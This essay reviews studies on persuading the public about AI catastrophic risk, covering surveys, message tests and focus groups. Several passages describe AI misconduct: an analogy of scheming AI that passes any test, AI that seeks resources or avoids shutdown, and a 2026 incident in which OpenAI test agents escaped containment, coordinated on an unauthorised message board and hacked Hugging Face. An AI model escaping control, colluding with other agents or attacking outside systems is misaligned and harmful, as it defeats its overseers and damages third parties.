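There are good reasons to agree. The friend has said nothing false, and doesn't have to win an argument about what AI can do, which the illustrator might never concede. The illustrator can oppose an AI company for her own reasons, and a lawmaker who receives her letter may not care what they are. The guide's author also thinks that people build identities around being on a side, even when they agree with their opponent more than they disagree. If so, finding common ground first could make a later correction easier. Campaigners have used this kind of agreement to bring people together in a London march and a US declaration.

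The claim about hoaxes is the weakest part of the argument, because a hoax and an existential risk call for different responses. Someone who thinks AI is a fad can wait for it to pass, and someone who thinks it is a con may want refunds or a rule against selling chatbots for work they can't do. Neither needs an international treaty against superintelligence, and both might find the idea absurd.

The illustrator does want something done, but she and her friend may want different laws. If a government made companies buy a licence before training a model on an artist's work, she would get most of what she asked for, but a rich company could pay the fees and train a more capable model. A limit on how powerful a model companies may train would address her friend's fear, but the image generators that copied her style could stay on sale. A minister could split the two of them by offering either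 law alone.

In its guide, ControlAI openly describes the aim as regulating "a sliver of AI", the outsizedly dangerous part, and letting the valuable part thrive. This should reassure people who enjoy ChatGPT, but the illustrator will probably conclude that her friend would leave image generators alone.

Some demands would serve both the friend and the illustrator. Licensing fees might slow training a little by making data more expensive, and a blocked data centre can't train any kind of model. So agreeing with the illustrator without correcting her suits a campaign for a single measure that both sides want. The friend can ask her which law would satisfy her, to find out whether such a measure exists.

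This approach also works only with listeners who want to stop AI. It is of little use with the casual users Kross wanted to reach, who would have to hear an argument about danger.

### Wilson's pilot study

Two small projects tested short arguments on Americans. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, kept hearing the same objections in conversations. One was that new technology always sets off fears of catastrophe that don't come true. It seemed to help to reply that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humans will always survive. To go beyond such impressions, Wilson ran a pilot study with 100 participants.

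Each participant read one of four texts, which took about three minutes on average. Twenty-five people read each text, 20 of them recruited through Prolific and five from among Wilson's friends and family. The texts covered:

- experts' warnings about AI
- the way AI can follow its instructions literally and seek resources or avoid a shutdown in order to do so
- an analogy about superintelligence
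- a story in which humans gradually lose control to AI.

In an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some will flatter the child and some have plans of their own. The child can't tell them apart, because a clever schemer will pass any test the child can think of. People training a superintelligence would have the same difficulty, since they choose between AI models by how the models behave in training and can't see what goes on inside them.

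Wilson then asked how the reading had affected participants' concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Of those who read the analogy, 52% (13 people) said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56% (14 people) said the same of their support for regulation. Across all four texts, 79% reported at least some increase in concern.

The story about gradual loss of control scored highest on average and the text on literal goals lowest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 and mistakenly takes it as evidence that the reading moved people moderately. The figure comes from the same comparison between the four texts, so it measures how far their scores differed from one another. It would be close to zero if every text had alarmed its readers equally.

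### The AI Impacts survey

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity go extinct or become "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

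In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument, a format that AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* illustrates. One argument is that humans will build highly capable AIs with their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future. The first counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

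AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and the results changed direction:

| | Wilson, superintelligence text | AI Impacts, first poll | AI Impacts, main poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 40 | 500 |
| Counterarguments listed | No | Yes | No |
| Question | How did the reading affect your concern? | How likely is catastrophe? Asked twice | How likely is catastrophe? Asked twice |
| Moved up | 52% at least "moderately" more concerned | 7 people | 20% |
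| Moved down | Not reported | 21 people | 15% |
| Did not move | Not reported | 12 people | 65% |

The average estimate in the main poll rose by "about 1.3%". AI Impacts doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but it's probably percentage points, because participants answered in percentages. Their estimates averaged 24%, so a relative increase of 1.3% would be only about a third of a point.

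Even the direction of this result is slightly uncertain. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it did no careful analysis or error checking.

### Why the two results look so different

The largest difference is probably that Wilson asked people to report changes in their own views. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* how misleading the answers to such questions can be. People often use them to state their opinion, whether or not the information changed it.

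In one of Graham and Coppock's experiments, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican former Minnesota state legislator whom a fellow legislator had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock then compared people who had read the accusation with people who hadn't. The accusation barely changed support among Democrats, who wouldn't have voted for him anyway, but lowered it among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, says two of the paper's numbers were wrong but its conclusions stand.

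SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a similar result for worries about COVID. When asked directly about change, 39% of respondents said they were more concerned, but only 17% were more concerned when the question format had people imagine what they would otherwise have thought.

Some of the 13 people in Wilson's study may have been worried about AI before they read about the eight-year-old. Wilson didn't ask about their concern beforehand, and the study had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. The friends and family may also have wanted to give an encouraging answer.

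The two projects also measured different things. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may begin to take that 10% seriously after reading the analogy, and honestly say that she is much more concerned. AI Impacts would have recorded no change, because her estimate was still 10%.

The counterarguments in the first poll probably explain why estimates fell, though that poll had only 40 participants and was separate from the later ones, so something else may have differed. Counterarguments don't always lower estimates. Estimates rose in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, but Soares could answer Kestin's objections there, while the poll's participants saw objections without replies. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each objection. A sceptical friend will usually have objections, so the first poll is closer to a real conversation, and a speaker who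 makes the argument without answering them may not get the rise of 1.3 points.

The answer format also affected estimates in the AI Impacts polls, where participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

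### Experts, music and the missing sceptics

The argument from expert opinion, which ControlAI recommends for sceptics, was the least effective at raising estimates, possibly because of its wording. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, but half the participants had estimates of 11% or more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that such people would naturally move down towards the experts' figure. Amodei's figure of 10% to 25% could have the same effect on someone who would have said 40%.

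The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example through very destructive tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent raised them less. This somewhat supports starting with dangers people can already imagine. But 500 people divided among 11 arguments leaves about 45 for each, too few for a reliable ranking.

One of the 11 arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Another LessWrong commenter noted that it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, so participants may have judged whether the claim was true and ignored whether it showed a threat to humanity. Someone who agrees with a friend's warning may be doing the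 same. Ratings often didn't match estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five, then lowered an estimate from 26% to zero.

"Substantially disempowered" is also vague. A third commenter could think of many things it might describe that are nowhere near as bad as extinction. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator could reasonably say that AI has disempowered her, and give a high estimate without thinking of extinction.

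Neither project recruited people like her on purpose or reported results for them separately. Wilson screened Prolific participants only for living in the United States, and AI Impacts polled Americans in general. Some participants may have hated generative AI and others used it every day, so the results can't show how either group responds to a short argument.

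## Leading with jobs and children: the Seismic message test

Wilson and AI Impacts compared ways of arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who want the public to put pressure on governments. They recommend opening with harms that people already feel close to, above all lost jobs and harm to children, rather than with catastrophe. The paper is a joint project of the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses surveys and media to raise concern about AI.

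The authors also want rules against catastrophic risk, but they think warnings of extinction have not built a movement that could win them. As one sign of this, they cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British government's summit that November had little effect on these searches. They rose slightly again in August 2025, just as news about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, set off a much larger wave of searches for "AI suicide".

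The paper treats the small rise as a by-product of the large one. The small rise might also mean that news of a present harm led some people to look up extinction, as advocates of bridging hope, but search totals can't show who searched or why.

### Three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages

People avoid thinking about death, so a warning that everyone may die could make them avoid the whole subject. The authors base this on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values.

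The research behind this covers subjects far from AI, including 1989 experiments on how reminders of death change people's reactions to those who break or uphold cultural values, a study of patients with advanced cancer, and another on how reminders of death hurt brands. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to messages about AI. It's also unclear what the theory predicts here, since a listener who defends their values when reminded of death might get angry with AI companies instead of changing the subject.

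People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every six months, it reaches four times its starting level after one year and 1,024 times after five. Someone who expects every year to add as much as the first would predict only 16 times the starting level after five years.

This bias could explain why a claim that AI may get out of control within months sounds absurd. But it should weaken warnings about jobs too, because people who underestimate how fast AI improves will also underestimate how soon it could do their work. It also doesn't apply to listeners who think AI is only autocomplete, because they don't believe text prediction leads to superintelligence, however fast it improves.

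The authors' remaining explanation is that extinction gives listeners nothing that refers to them personally. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is known as the self-reference effect. The studies the authors cite, from 1977 and 1997, are about memory, and a message can be memorable without getting anyone to sign a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, similarly argues that a story needs a victim or someone to rescue to make people act, and that extinction leaves no survivor to root for.

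*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing this. The researchers wrote stories about harms such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, each in two versions, one about a single victim and one giving statistics. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people read one story each. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The estimated difference was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.03, which is statistically significant but imprecise. The victims were strangers to the readers, so the result supports telling a story about one person more than it supports making the danger personal to the listener.

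*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war, is a possible counterexample to the idea that people look away from mass death. About 100 million people watched it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of the film's effect on attitudes to nuclear war.

The film is a weaker counterexample to the other two explanations. Viewers don't need to understand exponential growth to follow a missile attack, and the film showed families in Kansas whom American viewers could easily compare with their own. The authors also cite Nolan's study of the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which found that the film increased viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. So a long film may succeed with a subject that fails in a single sentence, the format Seismic tested.

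### Eighteen messages, four at a time

The test surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages within a theme used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

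Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 places for a message. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3.3 appearances per message for each respondent, or about 3,540 across the whole sample. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, and divide by its appearances. The counts in this table are invented:

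| Message | Appearances | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,400 | 500 | +0.25 |
| B | 3,540 | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 450 | 1,250 | −0.23 |

Message B scored zero because a quarter of the people who saw it thought it the best of the four and another quarter thought it the worst.

MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate messages one at a time because it makes them choose between messages. People who rate each message separately often give them all high ratings, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have done.

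### Jobs first and extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so it made little difference which of the three messages people saw. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

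Weapons of mass destruction did better as a theme than inequality and mental health. This matters for the psychological explanations because such weapons also threaten death on a huge scale, and most Americans have no personal experience of them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the theme's score, and note that the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. If that is right, people will consider a catastrophe when they can picture how it might happen, and the trouble with extinction by AI may be more that it is vague than that it is deadly.

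Much of the mental health theme's low score came from one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages averaged zero. Seismic takes this to mean that people chose those two as best and worst about equally often, though the same average could also come from people liking one and disliking the other.

This casts doubt on the authors' conclusion that the theme matters more than the wording. If one badly received sentence can lower the result for a theme of three sentences, the same may have happened to existential risk. The sentence also did badly even though it describes a familiar harm that could happen today, a person having a bad conversation with a chatbot.

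The authors also compared groups of respondents:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to messages about children and jobs |
| People without children | Messages about children came second |
| Women | More responsive than average to messages about children |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Existential risk came fourth of the six themes |
| Aged 25 to 34 | More receptive to messages about inequality |
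| Aged 35 to 44 | More receptive to messages about mental health |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | More receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among the youngest adults. That fourth place doesn't support the word "all", though it may be due to chance, because the sample probably included only a hundred or so people of that age.

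### From preferring a message to acting on it

MaxDiff scores are relative because every question produces one winner and one loser. If some messages score above zero, others must score below it. Any of the 18 messages might persuade a third of people in one country to sign a petition, while none would persuade anyone in another. The scores would still be identical if people in both countries favored the jobs message over the extinction message by the same margin, and likewise for the other messages.

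A message's score also depends on the other messages shown with it. With random sets of four, a message about existential risk appeared with at least one message about jobs or children about three-quarters of the time. A sentence about humanity's future may seem remote next to one about a child, but someone who hears it from a friend isn't choosing between it and other messages.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and their answers may be no more reliable than the reports of attitude change that Graham and Coppock studied. Someone who has worried about work for years may pick a message about jobs because they agree with it, even if it doesn't make them any more willing to act.

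Jobs came first in the message test, but Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs are the best subject to lead with. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. They also repeatedly brought up the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, as the worst that AI could do. Children may therefore be the better subject for a campaign.

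A randomised, preregistered British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab tested how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this total doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

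Extinction has ranked at the bottom in two studies that used different methods in different countries. This makes it much less likely that Seismic got that result merely because its three sentences about extinction were poor. But jobs, which ranked first in Seismic's test, ranked in the middle in the British study, and the winning theme there, the environment, wasn't among Seismic's six. A MaxDiff test can only find the best message among those it includes. Seismic's list also left out stolen art and slop, so its ranking doesn't show whether an illustrator would rather hear about jobs in general or about her own work.

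Even the British trial took place under artificial conditions. Social Change Lab says on its Manifund funding page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that one possible failure is that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise people outside them.

Neither study tested whether people who respond to a message about jobs go on to worry about catastrophe. Clearer Thinking found a related pattern when it asked people about 16 concerns, including job losses and plagiarism. People who were more worried about one tended to be more worried about others, and a single underlying level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This makes it more plausible that someone anxious about work will listen to a warning about catastrophe. But the pattern could equally come from a general dislike of AI, in which case teaching people about lost jobs would not change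 their view of superintelligence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard both subjects in one script, with a real incident in between.

### AI as one part of a wider grievance

The paper also draws on an earlier survey, from June 2025, in which Seismic questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States and four European countries. Seismic announced in its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025), that people think AI will make almost everything they care about worse. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. About two-thirds of parents would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI.

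Such figures can give the wrong idea of how much people care. Trippenbach and colleagues distinguish concern from salience, which is how highly the public ranks an issue against others. Most people express concern about AI when a pollster asks, but they rank it low among their priorities, and politicians give more weight to the rankings. Seismic's founder was more optimistic, saying in the press release that the survey "proves that AI already is a matter of public concern".

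Seismic aims to make AI more salient by connecting it to issues people already rank as important. In its focus groups, people talked about AI as something that happens to them, and as part of a larger story about money and power. One participant from Florida said that capitalism needs "the exploitation of free or cheap labor", and another from Illinois said that rich technology owners "just see dollar signs". Many also blamed social media companies. Their worries about work were often about respect and being replaceable, at a time when American unemployment was only 4.2%.

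Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) gives a similar account of American voters. According to the firm, voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system already rigged for the elite, and 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for the loss of whole industries.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which European workers looked more hopeful, with over 60% viewing AI and robots at work positively, and connect this with stronger labour protection. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (March 2026), a Swedish follow-up, complicates that explanation. Sweden is known for strong unions and help for people who lose their jobs, but the 2,013 respondents were more worried about AI and unemployment than people in the five earlier countries. Swedish women were much more pessimistic than men on most issues, but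 the two sexes agreed on unemployment, where those who expected AI to make things worse outnumbered those who expected an improvement by about 30 percentage points.

This wider grievance gives listeners something new to assimilate the warning to. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants placed AI within "a wider narrative of loss of control", meaning control over their own work and lives. Researchers who warn about superintelligence use "loss of control" to mean a machine that nobody can stop. If a speaker opens with jobs and then says that we are losing control of AI, a listener could agree wholeheartedly while thinking only of billionaires. That listener would no longer be thinking of slop, but would still have missed the warning about superintelligence.

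The researchers also used the survey to find promising audiences. Respondents placed themselves between two opposite statements on each of 15 questions. Many of the answers overlapped, so the researchers first used principal component analysis to reduce them to a smaller number of uncorrelated scores. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of overlapping clusters and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one.

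The researchers chose the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log L + k log n, where L measures how well the model fits the data, k is the number of quantities the model estimates and n is the number of respondents. A lower value is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the increase in k. This gave 20 clusters. The researchers picked five whose members were more inclined to civic action and either more concerned about AI or more exposed to it at work.

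The paper concentrates on two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly, follow politics and fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and richer, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. The first group likes the technology, as do the casual users Kross hoped to reach, but Kross also had non-voters in mind. The finding that both groups are likely to act is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose them for that tendency. Seismic tested the messages four months later on a separate sample, so the claim that these groups would respond to messages about jobs is based on the concerns they expressed in June.

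### Whether rules on everyday harms would reduce catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that if the advice leads millions of people to demand action on jobs and children, it could make a catastrophe less likely even if those people never think about extinction. They call the mechanism "policy demand". When many groups press for action on different AI harms, politicians have a reason to regulate AI as a whole, and the rules they write can go beyond the original complaint. They compare this with the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting policy on "the environment", though they offer the comparison as a heuristic and not a prediction.

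Their main example is suicide after conversations with chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for employees who report dangers. Governments could later use the same rules and inspectors for more dangerous systems.

The obvious objection is that rules on jobs or child safety may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. The table includes the measures the authors discuss and one common response to job losses. The last column is a rough judgement because much depends on how lawmakers write each rule.

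| Rule | Complaint behind it | Possible effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Harm to children | Almost none |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Lost jobs | None |
| Safety tests before release | Suicides | Useful if testers look for dangerous abilities, but too late for harm during development |
| Independent audits | Suicides | Useful if auditors can examine unreleased models |
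| Liability | Suicides | Encourages care, but nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Suicides | Useful, because employees could report any danger |

Testing how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager would not show whether the same model can break into other companies' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a rule that applied only on release day would not have prevented the attack.

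The worked example also comes from the wrong theme. Jobs scored highest in the message test, but the authors don't show how anger about unemployment would lead to audits or safety tests. People angry about unemployment would more naturally demand retraining, compensation or a tax on automation, and a government could grant all three while companies went on building more capable systems. The argument that concern would lead to demand for policy is much stronger for the theme of children.

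The LessWrong founder offers a precedent from Britain. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about how Instagram's algorithm promoted harmful content, and the coverage focused on children and social media. The founder says attention moved from bad content to the platform's design when the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament then passed the Online Safety Act, which gave the regulator Ofcom powers that ministers have kept extending, most recently to AI chatbots. This supports the idea that a law can expand beyond its original purpose. But it has expanded to closely related subjects, such as deepfake abuse and chatbots that talk to children, and an AI that escapes human control is much further from that purpose.

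California's experience is consistent with either view. In 2025 its legislature passed one law on companion chatbots and another that makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Worry about chatbots may have made the second law politically possible. But legislators still needed a separate law, written by people who already had catastrophe in mind. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the founder calls the overlap between the two kinds of rule "the least proven claim here".

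Trippenbach and colleagues accept most of this. They warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving regulators any lasting ability to act, and that opponents could dismiss the whole issue as a moral panic. They say that to prevent this, communicators must deliberately present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation.

If supporters joined because of a chatbot's effect on children, and nobody has told them why audits should cover loss of control, lawmakers can drop that requirement from a bill without hearing any complaint from them. If a communicator does explain it, supporters still have to make sense of the warning about catastrophe, and they may ask why they are only hearing it now. Soares avoids that question by starting with extinction.

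## Moving from present harms to catastrophe with a real incident: the 2026 dial tests

A campaign that recruits people through their concerns about jobs or children can avoid surprising them later by bringing up catastrophe in the same few minutes. The message-testing firm Engagious tried scripts that do this on American focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It held the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

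Engagious began with the usual theory of bridging, expecting that a speaker could win credibility by talking about people's present worries, then introduce catastrophic risk, and then turn to regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people's concern with the present "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet." But in the first round, opening with present worries did not make catastrophe plausible to conservatives.

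### How a dial test works

A dial test is a focus group in which participants react to a script as it plays, turning a dial or moving a slider up when a passage appeals to them and down when it doesn't. Software averages the positions and draws a line for each group, so researchers can see the sentence at which conservative men, for example, lost interest, and ask them why. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* describes using these reactions to learn why a message did or didn't move people, then adjusting the words. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different regions.

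The method can show where a script loses its audience, which Seismic's test of whole messages could not. But the line is an average, so, like a MaxDiff score near zero, it can hide a split between people who like a passage and people who dislike it.

The line also depends on what the researchers asked people to judge. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which dial-tested five policy messages in Britain, respondents rated how persuasive each message was. If they had rated how it made them feel, some might have turned the dial down during a frightening passage they fully believed. Engagious doesn't report which question it used, and its short summary contains no lines or scores.

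### The script from present problems to regulation

The script that Engagious recommends opens with five current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. Jobs and children had done best in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. An August 2026 survey by Just Capital (2026) supports including privacy. It asked Americans who support a pause on AI what they most wanted the pause to address. Privacy and data security came first with 21%, and job losses had only 10%. Another 20% chose a category that combined AI safety, losing control and AI causing harm, which is so broad that people worried about either extinction or deepfakes could have chosen it.

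Engagious's list doesn't include stolen art or slop. An illustrator would probably find dehumanisation closest to her complaint, but it entered the script only in the second round. The earlier version claimed that AI is making people dumber. Participants who used AI didn't think this was true of them, although concern about children's education and development was widespread. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, and slightly better still with liberals.

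The failure of "dumber" fits a survey by Clearer Thinking, in which 43% of participants worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves. People who use AI can't agree that it makes its users dumber without accepting an unflattering description of themselves. Calling AI "dehumanizing" puts the blame on the technology instead. But the word can refer to many things, such as a job application that no human read or a picture that nobody painted, so when listeners agree, the speaker can't tell which complaint they have in mind.

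After the current problems come "emerging problems", for which the second-round script used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The script then describes three future problems:

- people using AI to cause catastrophic harm
- people using AI to gain control over others
- AI threatening humans all by itself.

People are still in charge of the AI in the first two, and only the last is about losing control to a superintelligence. Engagious reports that participants found the future problems more plausible in the second round, but it doesn't give the reactions to each one, so the improvement may have come mostly from the dangers in which people use AI to do harm.

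The script ends with six measures that the government should take because the companies don't take safety seriously.

### Why warnings from company heads failed with conservatives

To make catastrophe plausible, the first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, because they run the companies that supply the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

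The liberals' reaction is a little surprising, since much of the distrust of company heads in the SciShow dispute came from people who see AI firms as greedy monopolists. Critics who write about AI may be much more suspicious than liberals in general. An admission of danger from a company head may also sound more honest to people who haven't followed the argument about hype.

Engagious doesn't explain why conservatives were unconvinced. They may have distrusted the three men, or they may have thought that a prediction isn't evidence, whoever makes it. The firm's remark that people had seen the risks as "conjecture" slightly supports the second explanation.

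Conservatives may also have rejected the warning because they disliked the remedy they expected to follow. The Daily Wire's September 2026 opinion piece *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* treats a warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as a pitch for regulation and slower innovation. In the focus groups, conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and mistrusted bureaucracy. They responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation".

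### The attack on Hugging Face as a message

For the second round, Engagious replaced the company heads with the story of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

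Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", after which people no longer saw the future problems as implausible fearmongering. The firm had expected present worries to make people more receptive to warnings about catastrophe, but had not foreseen that a script would also need a real case of harm.

The participants heard the story before investigators had published its full scale. OpenAI and the independent investigators released their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), six days after the last focus group. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that only one or two agents were previously thought to have attacked. The story was therefore persuasive without its most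 striking number. Adding the number might make it more alarming or make it sound like a film again.

The script had already prompted that comparison by acknowledging that the risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". In response, participants named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

This list is the best evidence from the tests about what people took the warning to mean. Someone who thinks of the computer in *2001*, which kills members of its crew, has understood that the warning is about more than spam. But in *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and household machines come to life and attack people. Someone who pictures AI that way expects malice, which is not what Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

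Communicators can use the incident to answer two kinds of sceptic. To someone who dismisses the warning as science fiction, they can reply that this incident really happened. To someone who knows AI through spam and fake images, and thinks of it as software that produces content on request, they can point out that nobody had asked the agents to attack a company outside the test. A listener can accept this while still thinking that everything AI writes is worthless, and without deciding whether AI understands anything.

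The incident answers the hype objection less completely. OpenAI was not selling the prototype, and describing how it lost control of its own agents would be an odd way to advertise. But a suspicious listener could point out that much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and that Wijk and colleagues investigated on its premises over six days. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. This should reassure people who already trust the investigators, but probably not someone who suspects the whole field of working for the companies.

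The Hugging Face story may also have worked because it gave people somebody to blame. OpenAI had built the agents and failed to contain them. The strongest messages in Diffusion's British dial tests identified who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Warnings from three company heads don't assign responsibility in this way, because they present the people responsible as concerned observers.

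### What changed between the two rounds

Engagious rewrote its script between July and August, so the incident was not the only difference:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Claim about AI's effect on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
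| Reaction to future risks | Liberals fairly convinced, conservatives not | Respondents no longer found them implausible |

The acknowledgement of science fiction may have caused some of the gain attributed to the incident. A listener who is thinking "this is *Terminator*" has less reason to object once the speaker has said it first. The better opening may also have helped by making people more willing to trust the rest. The company heads were removed when the incident was added, so part of the gain among conservatives could have come from no longer hearing from Altman.

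Researchers could separate the first two effects by randomly assigning people to four versions of the script: one with both the incident and the acknowledgement, one with only the incident, one with only the acknowledgement, and one with neither. Focus groups are too small for this, but they can suggest what to test. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how researchers discussed candidate frames in a type of focus group and tested them in survey experiments on a nationally representative sample. In total, 8,255 people took part in the research.

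Engagious doesn't report how many people were in each group. If there were eight, two conservative men who changed their minds would be a quarter of all the conservative men in that round. It also doesn't say whether it recruited new people for August. If the same people came back, they had already heard much of the argument.

The firm does not name a client, and no fuller account of the research seems to be public. It calls the script against regulation the "opposition" script, so whoever paid probably wanted stronger rules. That matters for the comparison between the two sides, but it doesn't make the findings false, since a campaign gains nothing from paying to be told that a bad script works.

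Engagious found that the opposition script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments". Participants doubted its promises of rapid advances in health, food production and the economy. They didn't see AI as the solution to its own demand for energy, or as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. An industry campaign might have written a better script, arguing, for example, that the agents were in a security test and that the answer is stronger containment. When AI Impacts showed people counterarguments in its first poll, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe fell.

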